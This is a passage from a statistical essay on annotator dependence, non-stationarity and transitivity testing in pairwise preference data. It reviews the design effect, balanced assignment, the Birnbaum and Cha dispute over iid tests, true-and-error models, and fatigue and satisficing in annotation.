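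The formula is 1 + (S − 1) rho, where S is the average over annotators of [(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²] / 2m.

S equals m when each annotator judges only one pair, and zero when each judges all three equally often. If the pair for each judgment is chosen at random, S averages 1. The errors then offset each other, and the iid variance is about right. The table gives the false-alarm rates of a nominal 5% test when each annotator makes 50 judgments and every pair receives the same total number of judgments.

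| Split of each annotator's judgments | S | False alarms, rho = 0.05 | False alarms, rho = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0 | 50 | 29% | 62% |
| 30, 10, 10 | 8 | 9% | 27% |
| Random | about 1 | about 5% | about 5% |
| 17, 17, 16 | 0.02 | 4% | 2% |

Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, found a formula of the same form for medical trials that compare two treatments across several hospitals. In their version, S measures how much the mix of treatments varies between hospitals. In their examples with ten hospitals and a rho of 0.10, the design effect was 0.91 when every hospital had nearly the same mix, 1.48 when the mix varied widely, and 4.28 when each hospital gave only one treatment. The formula is an approximation for large studies, but in simulations with as few as five hospitals it was within 8% of the exact value on average.

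In a balanced design, ignoring the grouping does not change the estimate. *Comparing methods to estimate treatment effects on a continuous outcome* simulated trials with balanced hospitals and found that analyses with and without a hospital term gave the same treatment effect. An analyst who treats the judgments in a balanced annotation study as iid likewise calculates the correct T but uses the wrong standard error to judge it.

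Scheffé published a test of this sort in 1952, as part of an analysis of variance for graded comparisons. Its "deviation from subtraction" term measures how far a pair's average departs from the difference between the two options' scores. Jameel (2025), in *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique*, applied the analysis to six kinds of potato chips. Thirty company employees each appear to have tasted all 15 pairs, but the model has no term for individual tasters, so their stable preferences are counted as error, which makes the test too cautious. Jameel reports no significant deviation, but the published sums of squares give an F ratio of about 3.2, well above the 5% cut-off of about 1.9, so the paper is useful mainly as an example of the design.

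### When tastes do not cancel

The cancellation is exact only on a linear scale. Most annotators pick a winner, and win rates are not linear in utility. Suppose half of the annotators have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the other half have 0, 1 and 2, and everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. In the pooled data every pair splits evenly, so a single scale fits. For an annotator in the first half, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and C beats A 12% of the time. These three rates add up to 1.58, and for an annotator in the other half they add up to 1.42. Both sums would be 1.5 if tastes cancelled completely.

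This leftover matters more as each annotator makes more judgments. When each annotator judges each pair only a few times, noise outweighs the leftover and the iid variance is still too large. In this example, the two errors balance at about 38 judgments of each pair per annotator. At 200, a nominal 5% test would give false alarms about 21% of the time. If the annotators' utilities were 0.2, 0.1 and 0 instead, the sum would be 1.5001, so mild tastes cancel almost completely even when annotators only pick winners.

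Position habits do not cancel around the loop either. If the interface always lists A before B, B before C and C before A, an annotator whose habit adds h to the first-listed answer adds 3h to T. If most annotators share the habit, it will shift the mean of T, and collecting more data will make a false alarm more likely. Listing the answers in random order turns the habit into noise, which the iid variance already includes. Showing each annotator each pair in both orders equally often cancels the habit's effect on a linear scale.

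A preference for longer answers cancels out of the sum, like any other liking for a system, if its strength is proportional to the difference in length. It does not cancel if the annotator gives the longer answer a fixed bonus g, however small the difference. Suppose A writes the longest answers and C the shortest. The bonus adds g to A against B, adds g to B against C and subtracts g from C against A, which leaves g in the total.

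Some tastes concern a particular pair. An annotator might find A's jokes irritating only when they appear next to B's sober prose. Cattelan describes a model by Tsai and Böckenholt that gives each person a separate random effect for every option against every specific opponent, and these effects have no reason to cancel around a loop. If they account for a share rho_p of the variance, and each annotator judges each pair r times, the factor for a balanced design becomes

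1 − rho + (r − 1) rho_p.

With rho = 0.3 and 17 judgments of each pair per annotator, a rho_p of about 0.02 is enough to bring the factor back to 1. A larger rho_p makes the iid test reject too often.

Annotators with pair-specific tastes have preferences that depart from a single scale. If these departures average out to zero across the population, such a rejection is correct for the people in the study but a false alarm if the question is about people in general.

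### Assigning pairs to annotators

Researchers can prevent the worst errors when they design the study. With three systems, they can give each annotator blocks of six judgments, with each block containing every pair once in each listing order. The analyst can then calculate T separately for each annotator and use the spread between annotators to measure error, which is the idea behind clustered standard errors. This recovers the power that the iid analysis loses. With rho = 0.3, a balanced design needs 30% fewer judgments than random assignment for the same precision.

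With more than three systems, tastes cancel completely only if each annotator judges every pair equally often. An annotator who judges only A, B and C against one another adds no net taste to that loop. But the loop through A, B and D also uses the average for A against B, and the annotator's taste isn't offset there because they didn't judge the pairs involving D. Ten systems make 45 pairs, or 90 judgments per annotator with both listing orders. If that is too many, random assignment is a reasonable second choice, but letting annotators specialise in one pair is not.

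*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on assignment. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 scores from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems. Three annotators scored each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing whose scores to use. They counted how often all the significant differences in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

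For English-German, this happened roughly twice as often when one annotator scored all the systems' translations of a document as when assignment was unrestricted. Giving each annotator the same number of translations from each system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though usually less. Equal numbers prevent a lenient annotator from raising the relative score of whichever system they happen to rate most often. Using the same document also removes the effect of tastes that apply only to certain texts, such as strict views on legal style.

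These results support balanced assignment for consistency tests only indirectly, because the annotators scored one translation at a time and Riley and colleagues measured the stability of rankings, not false alarms. But the mechanism is the same, because an annotator's general tendencies cancel when that person judges everything in the comparison. If the same-document rule were applied to preference data, one annotator would judge all three pairs for a prompt. That person would read every answer twice and might remember earlier choices, which would add a new source of dependence.

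Riley and colleagues also recommend dividing the work equally between annotators, but their data support this less clearly. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for English-German but less stable ones for English-Chinese, where annotators disagreed more about single documents and less about the systems overall. With a fixed budget, scoring twice as many documents once gave more stable rankings than scoring each document twice. An analyst who wants to separate the effects of annotators from those of prompts still needs several people to judge some of the same prompts.

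After the data have been collected, an analyst can partly correct for differences in severity by subtracting each annotator's mean score and dividing by their standard deviation. This made the unrestricted studies considerably more stable, and for English-Chinese it could make them as stable as the same-document design. It does not correct for an annotator's preference for one system over another, because a single mean per annotator cannot capture that preference.

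### Realistic values of rho

Annotation studies usually report agreement, which is different from rho. If each score is the sum of an item effect, an annotator effect (the annotator's severity) and a remainder, then agreement is the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same item, and it equals the item effect's share of the total variance. Rho is the correlation between one annotator's scores for two different items, and it equals the annotator effect's share. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so an agreement of 0.8 means that severity accounts for at most 20% of the variance.

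This ceiling can be very low. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators and an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for their averaged scores. The second figure implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.965 for a single annotator, so severity can account for at most 3.5% of the variance. If it accounted for all 3.5%, 50 scores per annotator would still give a design effect of 2.7.

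Agreement is much lower on more subjective questions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports agreement on ten questions about hateful comments, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.54, on whether a comment treats a group as inferior in status, to 0.81, on whether it is respectful. Roughly 19% to 46% of the variation therefore came from severity, personal taste and noise combined, which an agreement coefficient cannot separate.

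When every annotator scores every item, an analyst can separate differences in annotators' severity from other sources of variance. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this design with 12 people and 150 items, and split the variance between items, annotators and a remainder. To estimate the annotator variance, an analyst subtracts the remainder's mean square from the annotators' mean square and divides the result by the number of items. Severity cancels in a direct comparison, so for preference data it is more useful to estimate how much annotators vary in their liking for particular systems. This requires each annotator to judge each system on several prompts.

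Maurer and colleagues give a reason to expect moderate values of rho. In D3CODE, where more than 4,000 annotators rated the toxicity of online comments, they found that disagreement seemed to come more from individual reactions to particular comments than from annotators' characteristics or the comments alone. A reaction to one item does not carry over to the next, so it counts as noise and does not raise rho, as long as each annotator judges each item only once. In POPQUORN and a collection of hate-speech ratings, however, most of the clear effects came from the language of the comments.

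Medical trials offer a rough comparison. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* cites a review of 1,039 primary care variables with a median intraclass correlation of 0.01, and another of 198 surgical outcomes, 44% of which had an intraclass correlation above 0.05. For yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds vary between clusters with variance σ², it gives the intraclass correlation as σ²/(σ² + π²/3). If the log-odds of choosing A over B have a standard deviation of 0.4 across annotators, the intraclass correlation is 0.046.

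A rho of 0.05 is therefore a modest assumption for preferences between systems. A rho of 0.3 would require strong and lasting differences in taste, which are more plausible for style or politics than for factual accuracy. Workloads matter as much as rho when annotators specialise in particular pairs. WorldJen's seven annotators made an average of 385 judgments each. If each had judged only one pair, a rho of 0.01 would multiply the variance by 4.8 at that workload.

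## Repeated choices by the same person and the dispute over transitivity tests

Researchers often ask a person to judge the same pair more than once to estimate how noisy that person's choices are. Suppose an annotator has a settled preference between two summaries but picks the wrong one 15% of the time, by misreading or clicking the wrong button. Two judgments of the pair will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%. An analyst can work backwards from this rate of disagreement to the 15% error rate.

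The calculation underestimates the error rate if the annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it. If this happens 30% of the time, the reversal rate falls to about 18%, and the analyst will conclude that the error rate is 10%. A change in the annotator's preference between the two judgments has the opposite effect, because the analyst will count it as an error.

Psychologists have argued since 2011 about how much such problems undermine tests of transitivity. Most of the argument concerns one experiment with gambles, whose data both sides have analysed.

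### An experiment with 800 choices per person

In 1969, Tversky showed people pairs of gambles drawn as wheels of chance, each with a prize and a black area whose size gave the chance of winning it. He used five gambles, which make ten pairs, and presented every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober published a larger version, run on a computer, in which 18 participants each made 800 choices in a single session. Of these, 200 were between updated versions of Tversky's gambles, which ranged from a 45.8% chance of $22.40 to a 29.2% chance of $28. Another 200 were between similar cash gambles, and 200 were between gambles for prizes such as paperbacks or film rentals. The remaining 200 were distractors.

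Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, explain in *Reply* (2013) that the distractors were meant to make repeated pairs hard to recognise. The computer also cycled through the four kinds of choice, so at least 23 other choices came between two presentations of the same pair.

The results favoured transitivity, since the triangle inequalities failed clearly for only one of the 18 people. The test assumes iid answers and uses only the share of answers that favoured each gamble.

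Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitive preferences was weak, both in these data and in Tversky's. But he objected to the method because people whose preferences change during a session can be intransitive the whole time and still produce choice shares that satisfy every inequality.

### Three people with the same choice shares

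Birnbaum's *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (2012) illustrated the objection with three invented datasets. In each one, a person judges all ten pairs of five options, A to E, in each of ten successive blocks. For every pair, the person picks the alphabetically earlier option in six of the ten blocks.

- In the first dataset, those six choices fall in no particular order, and the data are compatible with iid choices.
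- In the second, the person follows the ranking A, B, C, D, E for six blocks and the opposite ranking for the other four.
- In the third, the person spends four blocks preferring B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D, but also A to E. Two blocks follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E. In the last four blocks, the person reverses every choice from the first four, so the cycle runs the other way.

The cycles in the third dataset are less strange than they may look. A person would produce the first one by choosing the larger prize when two gambles have similar chances of winning, and the better chance when the chances differ widely.

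All three datasets pass the triangle test, because every share is 0.6 and 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 is below 1. They also satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity. But the third person is intransitive in eight blocks out of ten.

Averaging the triangle sum P(ab) + P(bd) − P(ad) across blocks hides the cycles. For any ranking, the sum is either 0 or 1. In the third dataset, it is −1 in each of the first four blocks, 1 in the next two and 2 in the last four. Eight of these ten values are impossible for a ranking, but the average of all ten is 0.6, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding more blocks of the same kind would not reveal the cycles, because the average would remain 0.6.

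Changing preferences do not cause triangle-inequality tests to make the opposite mistake of rejecting transitivity when it holds. Cha and colleagues point out that if a person's choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities at every moment, so do their averages over the session. Averages of Bradley-Terry probabilities, however, need not fit a Bradley-Terry model, so an annotator who moves from one Bradley-Terry scale to another can fail a test of that model without ever having had cyclic preferences.

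### How a change over time looks like dependence

A change in preferences also makes judgments of different pairs look dependent, even if every choice is a separate draw. Birnbaum illustrates this with two urns, each holding 20% red and 80% white marbles. Somebody draws one marble from each urn, puts both back and repeats this 100 times. The draws are independent, so on average 4 of the 100 give two reds, 64 give two whites and 32 give one of each. If both urns are 80% red instead, on average 64 give two reds and 4 give two whites.

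Suppose somebody replaces the first pair of urns with the second after 50 draws. The expected totals are 34 double reds, 34 double whites and 32 mixed draws. Over all 100 draws, each position in the pair gives red half the time, so under independence we would expect 25 double reds, 25 double whites and 50 mixed draws. A chi-square test on the expected totals gives 12.96, well above the 5% cut-off of 3.84, even though no draw influenced any other.

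For an annotator, each urn could be a pair of answers, and drawing red could mean choosing the longer answer. If the annotator starts to prefer longer answers halfway through, their choices on the two pairs will agree more often than the overall shares predict. A standard test of independence on one person's repeated choices therefore tests independence and stationarity jointly, and a rejection does not show which of them failed.

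### Testing by shuffling the answers

If a person's choices are iid, the order of their 20 answers to a pair carries no information. Birnbaum turned this into two tests, building on a 2008 paper by Smith and Batchelder. The first works as follows:

1. Put the person's answers in a table with a row for each repetition and a column for each pair. The data for one set of five gambles fill 20 rows and ten columns.
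2. Take every two rows, which makes 190 combinations, and count the columns in which the answers differ. These are the reversals.
3. Calculate the variance of the 190 counts. For somebody who switches between two sets of preferences, some rows are nearly identical and others very different, so the variance is large.
4. Shuffle the answers within each column and calculate the variance again. Do this many times (he used 100,000 shuffles). The p-value is the share of shuffles with a variance at least as large as the original.

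The second test replaces the variance with a correlation. It averages the number of reversals between rows one repetition apart, two apart and so on, and correlates these averages with the distance. If preferences change gradually, rows further apart will differ more, and the correlation will be positive.

The variance test does not use the order of the rows, so it can detect a person who alternates at random between two sets of preferences. The correlation test checks for a trend over time. Neither test can detect every change. For example, if a person alternates at random between two sets of preferences that differ on only one pair, the choices look just like iid draws.

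Both tests distinguish the first invented dataset from the other two. The variance test gives the first dataset a p-value of 0.81, whereas for each of the others essentially none of the 10,000 shuffles matched the original variance. The correlation between reversals and distance is −0.11 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the other two.

Birnbaum then applied the tests to the real answers about the updated Tversky gambles. Four of the 18 people deviated significantly from iid on the variance test and six on the correlation test. Eight deviated on at least one test, compared with about two expected by chance. Fifteen of the 18 correlations were positive.

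Participant 2 was the clearest case. This person's answers, coded as 0 or 1, included 21 zeros in the first 40 choices and only 15 in the remaining 160. None of the 100,000 shuffles had as large a variance as the original data. With only 20 repetitions, the tests have little power, so the ten people who passed may have violated iid as well.

### The reply from Cha and colleagues

Cha and colleagues questioned whether the p-values could be trusted. They simulated 3,000 iid datasets from each of five sets of choice probabilities and applied both tests. At the nominal 5% level, the false-alarm rate was 4.2% to 5.6% for the variance test and 4.3% to 6.4% for the correlation test. The variance test's p-values were not uniformly distributed. Uniformity is expected for a continuous statistic, but counts of reversals are discrete. The false-alarm rate also seemed to depend on how the choices were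 coded. For one set of probabilities, swapping the labels 0 and 1 changed it from 5.6% to 4.2%.

The apparent effect of coding must be due to chance in the simulation, because the tests use only whether two answers differ, and swapping the labels does not change that. The 6.4% rate is harder to explain, because every shuffle is equally likely under iid, so the true rate should not exceed 5%, and 3,000 simulations would rarely overshoot by so much. But even a 6.4% rate would produce only about one rejection among 18 people, and the correlation test rejected iid for six.

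They also ran the tests on the other two sets of gambles. In each set, the variance test rejected iid choices for four to six people and the correlation test did so for five, but nobody had low p-values in all three sets. Cha and colleagues found this incoherent. The computer had interleaved the three sets, so it seemed odd for a person's choices to be iid on trials 1, 5 and 9 but not on trials 4, 8 and 12.

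Low power is enough to explain the pattern. If everybody violated iid in every set and a test had a 30% chance of detecting it each time, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of people would fail in all three sets, and the most likely number among 18 people would be zero.

Cha and colleagues reasoned that people would recognise the paperbacks and film rentals most easily, so if memory caused violations, those sets should have had the most. They didn't, which makes changing preferences a more likely explanation than memory, although 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of memory.

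People might also have needed time to settle in, and their early choices might have happened to make the overall shares look transitive. Cha and colleagues dropped the first four presentations of every pair and tested the triangle inequalities again. The model fitted about as well as before. The main exception was Participant 4's choices among the updated Tversky gambles, where the p-value fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

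Birnbaum had already singled out Participant 4 in 2011. With the gambles labelled A to E, this participant chose C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85% and E over D 90%, but E over B only 20%. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 repetitions. Birnbaum acknowledged that one person picked out of 18 for an unusual pattern is weak evidence of real intransitivity, but the pattern did not come from the early trials.

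Dropping the early trials addresses only a warm-up period. A person who switched from one intransitive cycle to its opposite halfway through the session could still pass the transitivity test.

### A reversal test with the wrong standard error

Cha and colleagues' main evidence for iid was a test that Smith and Batchelder had suggested. For each pair of gambles, it counts how often a person's answer differs from their previous answer to that pair. With 20 answers there are 19 chances for a reversal. If the person chooses one of the gambles with a fixed probability θ, the expected number of reversals is 38θ(1 − θ). Too few reversals suggest that the person gave similar answers in long runs, and too many suggest deliberate alternation.

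Eighteen people and 30 pairs gave 540 tests, of which 17 (about 3%) rejected iid. Because this was below the nominal 5%, Cha and colleagues concluded that the data had passed "with flying colors".

The test compares the number of reversals with its expected value, using a margin of about two standard errors. Smith and Batchelder had not supplied a standard error, so the reply derives one in an appendix. The formula for the variance is

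38θ(1 − θ) × [1 − 2θ(1 − θ)].

For somebody who chose one gamble 16 times out of 20, θ is 0.8 and the formula gives 4.13.

The derivation contains two mistakes. It adds the variances of the 19 comparisons as if they were independent, but consecutive comparisons share an answer, so a single unusual answer in the middle of a run creates two reversals. If θ were known to be 0.8, the correct variance would be 6.2.

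The second mistake has a larger effect in the opposite direction. The derivation treats θ as known, but the test estimates it from the same 20 answers. Much of the variation in the number of reversals comes from how many times a person gives the less common answer, and the estimate already takes account of that. Once the analyst knows that the split is 16 to 4, only the order of the answers can vary. The exact variance is then

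2 × 16 × 4 × (2 × 16 × 4 − 20) / (20² × 19) = 1.82.

This is the variance used in the runs test, a standard test of whether a sequence is in random order. The reply uses a variance more than twice as large, so its test rejects too rarely.

With a 16–4 split, the test rejects only if there are one or two reversals. Of the 4,845 possible orders, 20 meet this condition, so the size of the test is 0.4% instead of 5%. The test can never reject if a person gave the same answer 18 or more times out of 20. With a 10–10 split, its size is about 7%.

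The test in the reply can miss sequences that would be unlikely in a random order, as Participant 2's answers show. For two of the ten pairs, this person gave the less common answer four times, three of them in the first three presentations. Each sequence has three reversals, and a random order would produce three or fewer only 2.3% of the time. The test rejected none of this participant's 30 pairs, including these two.

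The 17 rejections are therefore not good evidence that the choices were iid. If the choices were iid, there might have been more or fewer than 17 rejections, depending on how many of the 540 splits were lopsided. An exact runs test on the same data would give a clearer answer.

### Birnbaum's answer

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, objects that testing one pair at a time cannot detect dependence between pairs, just as heights alone cannot show whether height and weight are correlated. The triangle test relies on independence between pairs as well as within them. Birnbaum does not mention the standard error.

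He also disputed the claim that his results had failed to replicate. Across the three sets of gambles, 29 of the 108 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about five expected by chance. He calculated that even a stricter count of 25 would occur by chance less than one time in a billion.

That probability is too small, because it treats the 108 tests as independent although each person supplied six of them. A safer comparison uses one test on one set of gambles. The correlation test rejected iid for at least five of the 18 people in every set, and the probability of five or more false alarms among 18 people is 0.0015. When Birnbaum combined each person's answers to all 30 pairs in one table, which should increase power, 13 of the 18 deviated from iid on at least one of his tests.

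In studies by Birnbaum and Bahra, 136 people answered several sets of 20 questions more than once, in blocks separated by many other tasks. Eighteen people reversed all 20 answers in a set at least once from one block to another, and one of them reversed all 60 answers across three sets. If a person's answers were iid, two answers to the same question would differ with probability at most ½, so the probability that all 20 differed between any two blocks would be less than one in a million. Birnbaum concludes that these people had changed their preferences.

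### Separating errors from changed preferences

A model that allows preferences to change must also allow for errors, because errors alone can break the triangle inequalities. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of a person who always prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z. If this person makes errors 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third, the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. This exceeds the limit of 1 even though the preferences never change or form a cycle.

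His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a short block of questions but may change between blocks. Answers match these preferences except when the person makes an error, and errors are independent of one another. To separate errors from changes of preference, researchers ask every question twice within a block. Under the model, a reversal within a block must be an error, while a difference between blocks can also come from a changed preference.

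Let p be the share of blocks in which a person truly prefers B to A, and let e be the error rate. For a pair that the person judges twice in each block,

- P(B both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- P(A both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
- P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

Suppose a person chooses B twice in 50 blocks out of 100, A twice in 30, and one of each in 20. The reversal rate of 20% implies an error rate of about 11%, and p is then 0.63. Independent choices with the same overall share of 60% for B would have given B twice in 36 blocks. The choices are therefore dependent in this model, even though the errors are independent.

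The same equations can describe a group of people who each judge the pair twice in a single block, with p as the share of people who truly prefer B. Birnbaum used them to reanalyse a study in which 327 people judged ten pairs of gambles twice. For one pair, 75 people chose the riskier gamble both times, but only about 37 would be expected to if the two choices were independent. The true-and-error model fitted these answers well with an error rate of 12%. It also fitted the other nine pairs, whereas the independence model fitted all ten badly. Part of this dependence comes from stable differences between people, as it does when analysts pool judgments from different annotators.

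With three pairs, an analyst can use the model to test transitivity. There are eight possible sets of true preferences, two of which are cycles. The analyst fits the model with all eight, fits it again with the two cycles excluded, and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse.

Birnbaum demonstrates this with an invented dataset of 200 blocks in which every share is 0.6, so the data pass the triangle test. The full model fits well, with error rates of 25%, 20% and 15%. In the fitted model, the person's preferences form one cycle in a third of the blocks and the opposite cycle in the rest. Excluding the cycles raises the chi-square statistic by 96.8 on two degrees of freedom, so this comparison decisively rejects transitivity.

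### How much the model assumes

Cha and colleagues had argued that true-and-error models face a dilemma. If a person's true preferences stay fixed throughout the study, the model cannot distinguish the three invented datasets, because it fits each as the ranking A, B, C, D, E with a 40% error rate. If true preferences can change at any moment, the model can fit any data and explains nothing.

The model avoids this dilemma by letting preferences change only between blocks, and Birnbaum gives examples of data that would refute it. For example, the model requires switches from A to B within a block to be as common as switches from B to A, so it would fail if a person made 32 of the first kind and only 12 of the second. An annotator who learns something between the first and second judgment could produce such a pattern.

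But the researcher decides where the blocks begin and end, and participants may not know where those boundaries are. Cha and colleagues note that in the experiment with 800 choices, some pairs appeared a second time before others had appeared at all. It makes little sense to assume that a person's preferences changed between those blocks but not within them. That experiment also never repeated a pair within a block, so its data cannot separate errors from changes of preference in the way the model requires.

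Birnbaum treats the assumption of stable preferences within a block as an approximation. He cites simulations he and Quan published in 2020 in which preferences changed within sessions. The fit test correctly rejected the model, but comparing the model with and without cycles still gave the right answer about transitivity.

Memory is a more awkward problem, because annotators are more likely to remember their first answer when a question is repeated within a short block. A perfectly transitive annotator with a 15% error rate on each of three pairs will give cyclic answers 12.8% of the time through errors alone. If memory hides some of the reversals and the analyst estimates the error rate at 10%, the expected rate of cycles is only 9%, and the analyst may attribute the excess to intransitive preferences.

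Researchers put unrelated questions between the two presentations to prevent this, but how many they need has to be determined empirically. Birnbaum doubts that three intervening questions, or even 75, guarantee independence.

### Later experiments

Evidence of real cycles became stronger when researchers changed the gambles. In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna published a study with sets of three gambles like these, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

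| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

If a person plays the gambles separately, X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 people to judge 33 pairs twice. In a 2020 reanalysis with the true-and-error model, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of the preference patterns formed this cycle and 18% formed the opposite one. Butler agreed that the gambles had produced systematic intransitivity.

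A group study cannot show whether a few people are intransitive all the time or many people are intransitive occasionally. Birnbaum therefore asked 22 people to judge each pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart.

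These results come from a preprint by one side of the dispute. The estimates of intransitivity depend on the true-and-error model, but the link between distance and reversals does not, and it matches the pattern in the earlier experiment.

In this study, twice as many people showed changing preferences as showed intransitive ones. A researcher who asks annotators to judge the same pairs in several sessions should record the session of each judgment. Without that record, nobody can repeat the correlation test or tell whether a reversal happened within or between sessions.

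## Fatigue, learning and drift during annotation

An annotator's choices can change within a session as well as between sessions. Someone who compares answers for three hours may get tired, get better at the task, or start looking for different things in an answer. The effect on a consistency test depends on the kind of change and on when the annotator judged each pair.

### Guesses, runs and shifting standards

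Tired annotators may start to guess. If an annotator prefers A to B 80% of the time when paying attention, but answers at random on half of the late judgments, A wins 65% of the late ones. This breaks stationarity, because A's chance of winning has changed. It doesn't create correlation between neighbouring judgments, because the outcome of one guess doesn't help predict the next.

Runs of identical answers do create such correlation. Suppose the interface places the two answers on the left and right at random, and an annotator repeats the previous click with probability r and otherwise judges afresh. The left-hand answer still wins half the time throughout the session, so stationarity holds. But neighbouring clicks have a correlation of r, clicks two apart have a correlation of r², and so on. Over a long session, this multiplies the variance of the left-hand share by

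(1 + r) / (1 − r).

When r = 0.2, the factor is 1.5, and a nominal 5% test of whether the left-hand answer is chosen half the time gives a false positive about 11% of the time.

When an annotator repeatedly clicks left without reading, the clicks are correlated, but random placement keeps that correlation out of the record of which answer won. Answer A is equally likely to be on either side each time, so it wins with probability ½ regardless of what happened before, as if the annotator were guessing. If A were always on the left, each of those clicks would count as a win for A.

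If an annotator's standard shifts, their judgments are not stationary, even if they judge every pair carefully. Suppose A writes the most detailed answers and C the briefest. An annotator who likes detail chooses A over B and B over C, then comes to prefer brevity and chooses C over A. The record contains a cycle, although the annotator had a consistent ranking at every moment. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 6%, the triangle sum is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.06 = 1.54, above the limit of 1. Cha and colleagues point out that changing preferences cannot break the triangle inequalities, but this holds only if the annotator judges every pair over the same stretch of time.

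### When one pair comes last

Guessing can also make a ranking look inconsistent. If an annotator's choices fit a Bradley-Terry scale on which A beats B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C just as often, then A should beat C 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1).

If the A–C pairs all come late in the session, when half of the answers are guesses, A beats C only

½ × 94% + ½ × 50% = 72% of the time.

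The choices appear to violate both strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 80%, and Bradley-Terry, the latter by a wide margin. With about 40 independent judgments of each pair, a test of whether the log-odds sum to zero around the loop would reject Bradley-Terry 80% of the time.

Now suppose the pairs come in random order and a quarter of all answers are guesses. A beats B 72.5% of the time, B beats C 72.5% and A beats C 83%. Strong stochastic transitivity holds again. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two rates imply that A should beat C 87% of the time, so a large enough sample will still lead us to reject the model. We now need about 1,100 judgments of each pair for an 80% chance of rejecting it.

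Random order therefore removes the false violation of strong stochastic transitivity but leaves the false rejection of Bradley-Terry. A single utility scale still describes the choices, because guessing pulls every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, so each rate still depends only on the difference in utility. The curve relating that difference to choice probability is flatter than the logistic curve and never rises above 87.5%. Rejecting Bradley-Terry here is evidence of inattention, not of cycles.

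Learning produces the opposite error when the A–C pairs come last. If half of the early answers are guesses and none of the late ones are, A beats B and B beats C 65% of the time each, while A beats C 94% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, but Bradley-Terry predicts only 78% for A over C from the two 65% rates, so the observed preference looks too strong to fit the scale.

Guesses can also hide real inconsistency. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C only 30%. The triangle sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could have produced these rates. If a quarter of the answers are guesses, the rates become 65%, 65% and 35%. The sum falls to 0.95, so the choices pass the test no matter how many judgments the analyst collects.

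### Survey satisficing

In 1991, Jon Krosnick set out the main theory of why survey respondents stop putting effort into their answers. To answer a question well, a respondent has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. Respondents take shortcuts, which Krosnick called satisficing, when the question is hard or when they lack the ability or motivation to answer it properly. Some go through all the steps carelessly and choose the first option that seems reasonable. Others skip recall and judgment, and give everything the same rating or choose at random.

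An annotator who gets tired and takes the first acceptable answer is satisficing in Krosnick's sense. A researcher may mistake this for evidence that people choose this way even when they are alert and care about the result. Suppose an annotator compares both answers properly for three-quarters of a session, then takes the first-listed answer whenever it is good enough, which it is 90% of the time. The first-listed answer wins 50% of the early judgments and 90% of the late ones, or 60% overall. With 400 judgments, a swap test would almost certainly detect this order effect, even though three-quarters of the choices involved no satisficing.

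Splitting the session by time would show the difference. A steady 60% from start to finish would fit general satisficing better but wouldn't prove it, because a badly paid annotator may put in little effort from the first judgment. A researcher could run shorter, better-paid sessions and check whether the order effect persists.

### Evidence of fatigue

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, their native language, in seven batches of 500. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop between the fourth and fifth batches.

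Runs of identical labels also got longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two annotators and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more labels became more common from the fifth batch onwards, mainly for the same two annotators.

Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but a change in how often annotators use each label could also lengthen runs. An annotator who uses three labels equally often and judges every tweet independently will produce runs averaging 1.5 labels. If the shares change to 60%, 30% and 10%, the average rises to 1.85, even if the judgments remain independent. Shuffling the labels within each batch would show how long the runs should be by chance.

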